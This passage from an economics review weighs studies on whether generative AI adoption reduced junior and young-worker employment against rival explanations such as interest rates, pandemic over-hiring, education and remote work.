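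Junior employment at adopters began to fall in early 2023, yet more than half of these firms posted their first integrator ad in 2024 or later. This timing does not fit well with a simple account in which AI replaced junior workers. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms held back on hiring because they expected AI to take over junior tasks, though they cannot test this directly. When they aligned firms by the date of their first ad, junior employment tracked that of other firms for the two years before the ad and was 8% lower two years after it. That pattern is harder to attribute to a general slump.

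However, about 24% of adopters were in the information sector, compared with 6% of other firms, so the end of the technology hiring boom could have hit them harder. The 9% estimate remained after adding firm-time effects and controls for how junior employment was changing in each broad industry. Adopters had also not cut junior jobs more than other firms after unexpected interest-rate rises between 2015 and 2021, although rates rose far more steeply in 2022 and 2023.

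Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that job ads capture the use of ordinary chatbots, which need no specialist to install them. Hosseini and Lichtinger accept that the ads miss "silent" adoption by employees, but argue that this puts AI users in the comparison group, which would make their estimate too small. As a check, they looked at workers' descriptions of their own jobs on LinkedIn. The share mentioning generative AI rose by about 3.5 percentage points at firms classed as adopters and 0.7 points at other firms.

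Both results could be right. Encouraging staff to use ChatGPT may change little, while hiring specialists to rebuild work around AI may reduce the need for junior workers. The Danish comparison is fairer because its adopters and non-adopters are more alike, but the American measure is probably better for identifying the firms that changed most.

### A second Danish study

In September 2026, economists at Denmark's central bank published results that seem to conflict with the earlier Danish ones. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, used an official survey in which firms report whether they use AI. They compared each firm's employment with its earlier trend. Firms that first used AI in 2023 fell further below their trend than non-adopters did, by 6% after two years and 11% by late 2025. The study found no effect on wages.

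| Study | Who counts as an adopter | Records end | Adopters relative to others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Workplaces where staff say the employer encourages chatbots | December 2024 | No detectable change in total hours or the early-career share |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Firms that advertised for a GenAI integrator | March 2025 | Junior employment about 9% lower |
| Bonin and colleagues | Firms that first reported using AI in 2023 | Late 2025 | Total employment 11% lower |

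The extra year of records explains only part of the disagreement, because the 6% gap after two years is already well outside Humlum and Vestergaard's 2% limit. Firm size may explain more. Bonin and colleagues found the entire gap at adopters with fewer than 100 full-time workers, while Humlum and Vestergaard's averages probably give more weight to large workplaces, where more people answered the survey. The central bank's method would make a return to normal growth look like an effect of AI if small adopters had been growing unusually fast before 2023.

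The details fit the AI explanation fairly well, though. The gap came from reduced hiring, not layoffs. At firms that adopted AI, employment fell 25% below trend in AI-exposed occupations, compared with 7% in others. According to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026), the bank found the slowdown most evident among younger and more educated workers.

The bank found no clear effect on total employment in Denmark. Signe Krogstrup, one of its governors, suggested that people who might have joined the adopting firms had found jobs elsewhere. If so, comparing adopters with non-adopters counts those people twice and overstates the jobs lost.

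## Interest rates, the hiring slowdown and other explanations

The Danish records suggest that young workers lost ground mainly for reasons other than their own employers' adoption of chatbots. For the United States, the best-developed alternative explanation is monetary policy. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) argued that the Stanford pattern was the predictable result of the sharpest rise in interest rates in four decades. Both are economists at Google, and Curto Millet is its chief economist. Google sells AI models and would benefit if the public stopped blaming AI for lost jobs, but their argument is specific enough to judge on the evidence.

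### Job ads fell before ChatGPT

Iscenko and Curto Millet analyzed more than 238 million US job postings from September 2019 to August 2025, ranking occupations by the same exposure scores as the Stanford study. Postings for the most exposed quintile peaked in March and April 2022, then fell sharply for the rest of the year. The Federal Reserve had begun raising rates in March, while ChatGPT was not released until the end of November.

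When firms stop hiring, employment falls gradually, as people leave and nobody replaces them. The drop in headcount that begins around November 2022 on the Stanford charts could therefore be the delayed result of employers' decisions in spring 2022. In software engineering and customer service, the occupations the Stanford paper highlighted, almost half the total decline had happened by June 2023. For AI to have caused that early decline, companies would have had to evaluate the technology, reorganize their work around it and change their hiring in about six months. OpenAI did not launch ChatGPT Enterprise, with its privacy assurances for companies, until August 2023. In late 2023, fewer than 10% of large businesses in a Census Bureau survey planned to use AI to produce goods or services within six months.

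To explain why exposed jobs were hit hardest, Iscenko and Curto Millet looked at which sectors those jobs are in. About 38% of workers in the most exposed quintile are in information, finance and insurance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed. The two economists consider these sectors especially sensitive to the cost of capital. They also found that postings for exposed occupations fell more than others in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the cause. The ADP records don't fit this finding well, because they show hiring rates falling less in exposed occupations during the pandemic.

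### A year without hiring

A hiring freeze also shrinks the youngest age group first, even if employers treat every age alike. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagined an occupation with the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65. If there are 100 at each age, 400 are aged 22 to 25. Employers then hire nobody and lay nobody off for a year.

Everyone gets a year older. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and leave the youngest group, and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so 300 people remain:

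(300 − 400) / 400 = −25%

The group aged 26 to 30 loses 100 people who turn 31 and gains 100 who turn 26, so it stays at 500. The older groups stay the same size for the same reason. A researcher comparing age groups would find a 25% fall among the young and no fall in any other group.

The example explains the age pattern, but to explain the gap between exposed and other occupations, a freeze must also hit the exposed ones harder. This could happen because exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later. In an occupation that recruits at 18, the same freeze would leave the size of the youngest group unchanged, because last year's 21-year-olds would refill it.

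Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they find a similar gap among occupations that do not require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21. The sample of younger workers is smaller and more volatile. In both groups, hiring rates in more and less exposed jobs are normally closer together, so the starting age cannot easily explain the whole gap. However, these results do not explain why employers cut hiring more in exposed jobs.

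### Are exposed jobs more sensitive to interest rates?

The Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied in February 2026 in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. Iscenko and Curto Millet had cited Zens, Böck and Zörner (2020) for the finding that rate rises disproportionately affect workers whose tasks are easy to automate. But that research predates ChatGPT, and jobs that older machines could automate are not necessarily the ones exposed to language models. The Stanford researchers compared the 2020 estimates of how employment in different occupations responds to monetary policy with their own AI exposure scores, and found that the more exposed occupations were on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI.

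In August 2026, they added this measure as a control in their occupation-level comparison. The table gives the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed quintiles for workers aged 22 to 25, from November 2022 to June 2026. A value of −0.179 means growth was 17.9 percentage points lower in the most exposed quintile. The authors prefer the sample of firms with records since 2018 because it includes the years before the pandemic.

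| Control added | Firms with records since 2018 | Firms with records since 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −0.179 | −0.193 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −0.178 | −0.174 |
| Remote work | −0.152 | −0.185 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −0.091 | −0.059 |
| All three | −0.080 | −0.051 |

Controlling for interest-rate sensitivity made almost no difference to the estimate in the preferred sample. However, the sensitivity estimates, by Zens and his coauthors, come from rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected goods industries. They are not broken down by age, and they use broader occupational categories than the AI scores. The 2022 rate rises may have worked differently, by cutting off cheap funding for software companies. A control that measures sensitivity badly would leave the estimate unchanged even if interest rates explained much of the fall. The result weakens the claim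 that AI-exposed jobs are generally more sensitive to rates, but it doesn't rule out a larger effect in 2022. Tucker's government hiring data were also consistent with some effect from interest rates.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also point out that the gap kept widening after rates peaked and began to fall. This is a better argument than the control, but it isn't decisive, because a gap can grow for as long as hiring stays low. In the hiring-freeze example, a second year without recruits would cut the youngest group by half. Anyone who blames interest rates still has to explain why hiring stayed especially low in exposed jobs after borrowing became cheaper.

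The Stanford researchers have largely accepted the criticism of the early part of the decline, because the fall becomes statistically significant only in 2024 when they include firm-time effects. Much of the decline up to June 2023 is therefore poor evidence for an effect of AI. The later start also makes AI a more plausible cause of what followed, since companies by then had better tools and had had more time to adopt them.

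### Unemployment claims and the pandemic boom

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, tested the timing with unemployment insurance records. Three of the five authors are affiliated with the Stanford lab behind the payroll study, and Morgan Frank is also affiliated with Microsoft's AI Economy Institute. The team calculated the "unemployment risk" in each broad occupation by dividing the number of people claiming unemployment insurance by the number employed. This risk is usually 20–80% lower in occupations highly exposed to AI than in unexposed ones. The gap widened during the pandemic, narrowed sharply from early 2022, and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025.

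They then tested whether the change followed ChatGPT or interest rates. In a regression that ignored interest rates, exposed occupations appeared to have a large additional rise in risk after ChatGPT's launch. Once they allowed the effect of exposure to vary with the Federal Reserve's policy rate, the additional rise was no longer significant. This supports the interest-rate explanation, but there is only one national policy rate, and it was high during most of the period when AI was spreading. Anything else that began to hurt office workers in early 2022 and persisted could produce a similar result. Frank and colleagues say that their design identifies timing, not causes.

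Unemployment claims also exclude graduates who have never had a job, so the researchers examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 and 2022 were less successful than earlier classes at getting jobs in the tenth of occupations most exposed to AI, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT launched. They were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs, and neither shortfall changed sharply at the launch. This looks more like a weak job market for graduates in general than AI replacing particular tasks.

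After ChatGPT's launch, the Stanford gap kept widening but unemployment risk did not keep worsening. Both findings can be true because unemployment claims count people who have lost jobs, while the Stanford gap comes mainly from people whom firms never hired.

The pandemic offers another explanation for the early decline. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed quintile rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points:

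13 − 30 = −17

According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the 13-point gain had disappeared by about November 2022, and exposed occupations then fell 17 points below where they had been before it. If young workers were only losing their pandemic gains, the fall should have stopped in late 2022.

This calculation does not fully account for the hiring boom that skeptics have in mind. The relative gain peaked in mid-2020, probably in large part because lockdowns put cleaners and dishwashers out of work while office staff worked from home. Job ads peaked almost two years later. Firms that hired too many people in 2021 might well cut junior recruitment below its old level for a while. But many of those recruits would now be 26 to 30, and if they had stayed, employment at that age should be unusually strong in exposed occupations. Instead, it has grown more slowly there than in the least exposed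 ones.

A change to Section 174 of the US tax code that took effect in 2022 required companies to spread the deduction for domestic research costs, including software developers' salaries, over five years instead of claiming it at once. This made developers more expensive just as demand for them was falling. Frank and colleagues describe the effect on employment as a hypothesis and know of no peer-reviewed estimate of it. The rule could help explain the decline in software employment, but not the decline that remains when the Stanford researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

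### Education

Controlling for education reduces the Stanford estimate far more than controlling for interest rates does. Including the share of each occupation's workers who have a degree roughly halves the estimate, from −0.18 to −0.09, and leaves it significant only at the 10% level. With the same control, the estimate is no longer significant in the sample of firms with records since 2021.

Whether this undermines the case that AI reduced employment depends on why education matters. If pandemic schooling left recent graduates less prepared, or demand for graduates fell for reasons unrelated to AI, education would be a rival cause and the smaller estimate would be the better one. But if chatbots replace the kind of knowledge people learn at college, AI would reduce employment partly by reducing graduate jobs, and controlling for education would remove part of the effect the researchers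 want to measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present the two estimates as a range.

It is hard to separate the effect of AI exposure from a wider problem for graduates, because no occupation in the least exposed quintile has more than 35% graduates, which leaves no unexposed graduate jobs to compare with the exposed ones. The researchers therefore looked separately at occupations where over 70% of workers have degrees and those where fewer than 30% do. In the graduate occupations, employment of young workers fell overall, and exposure made less difference than in the main results. In the occupations with few graduates, employment grew in the least exposed jobs and fell in the most exposed. A problem confined to graduates would not produce this pattern in jobs that few graduates hold, but the weak relationship within graduate jobs weakens the case for attributing the decline to AI exposure.

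Frank and colleagues take the effect of the education control as a sign that the whole graduate market was in trouble. *Graduating into Disruption*, a Census study, offers some evidence against that view. It compared college majors, so everyone in it had been to college, and the graduates most exposed to AI still had larger losses. But exposed majors may differ in other ways, including how much they depend on technology hiring.

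### Remote work

Many of the jobs most exposed to AI can also be done from home. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between occupations' rankings on AI exposure and on suitability for remote work. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both rankings, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom. Remote work might discourage junior hiring because new staff need supervision and learn by working alongside colleagues. Research cited in the paper found that software engineers who sat near their coworkers received 18.3% more feedback.

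Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job ads in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They first estimated the effects of AI exposure and remote-work exposure separately. A two-standard-deviation increase in either predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025, and about 3 points in the share of ads requiring no more than three years' experience. When they estimated both effects together, the remote-work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and often became statistically insignificant.

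Firms and regions that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021–2022 also hired relatively fewer juniors in 2023–2025 than similar firms and regions that had not. This evidence from employers' actual adoption of remote work makes the remote-work explanation more convincing than a correlation between two exposure scores alone would. But the study is about the balance between junior and senior hiring, and it states that its findings do not exclude a strong effect of AI on the labor market.

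The two teams' results conflict even when they use the same remote-work measure. In the Stanford payroll data, adding this measure only reduces the AI estimate from −0.179 to −0.152. The decline also appears in exposed jobs that are hard to do remotely, such as bank teller, file clerk and receptionist. Brynjolfsson and colleagues then followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. They suspect that differences in the data explain the conflict. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job ads and classified people as junior partly by role, while the Stanford replication used payroll records and age. A 35-year-old who takes an entry-level job would count as junior by role but not by age.

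Remote work and AI may also have reduced employment in combination. The economist David Deming suggested in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, published in Forked Lightning, that the pandemic split junior office jobs into separate tasks that machines could read, which left firms that had gone remote better placed to hand those tasks to AI. If he is right, a regression that divides the decline between the two causes would be misleading, because some of the job losses would have required both.

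### Low hiring and few layoffs

All these explanations concern a labor market where employers have kept their workers but hired few new ones. Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called it a "low-firing, low-hiring environment" in September 2025, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Effects of a “Low-Fire, Low-Hire” Economy on Workers* (2026).

In June 2026, the economists William Rodgers and Alice Kassens argued in the St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* that weak hiring accounts for most of young adults' employment trouble. The share of recent college graduates with a job had fallen by 3.2 percentage points since April 2023, when the labor market was at its tightest. The employment rate for everyone aged 18 to 24 had fallen by 2.2 points by December 2025, while the rate for people aged 25 to 64 had barely changed.

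A week later, the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) tried to divide the decline among five possible causes. Its argument is about the business cycle, and falling job openings accounted for the largest share, but AI also played a large role. Growing demand for AI skills accounted for about 45% of the fall in the employment rate of 18- to 24-year-olds and a third of the rise in their unemployment.

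These percentages are rough. Rodgers and Kassens measured AI by the number of job ads that asked for AI skills, not the number of jobs that AI replaced. Job openings are also an imperfect measure of the business cycle. If a firm uses a chatbot and therefore never advertises a junior post, the calculation would attribute the missing ad to the cycle. Some of the results are hard to believe. The shrinking of manufacturing supposedly raised the employment rate of recent graduates by 2.2 points, almost offsetting the 2.6 points lost to fewer openings. The five factors together predict a fall of only about 1.1 points for these graduates, a third of the actual fall. The calculation supports the view that fewer openings and AI both matter, but it doesn't establish how much each contributed.

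### Several causes at once

The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US also allowed for several possible causes in their November 2026 report, *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. The report is about a shortfall of 1.5 million white-collar jobs, or about 4.5% of the 33.4 million expected from the earlier trend.

Irwin and Brown reported that in the year to June 2026, entry-level jobs' share of postings in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. Across the broader economy, the share was almost unchanged. This difference is harder to explain by a general hiring slowdown, though the industries that use AI most may also be those hit hardest by higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom. The researchers acknowledge that AI, interest rates and the end of the boom may all have contributed to the shortfall in entry-level jobs.
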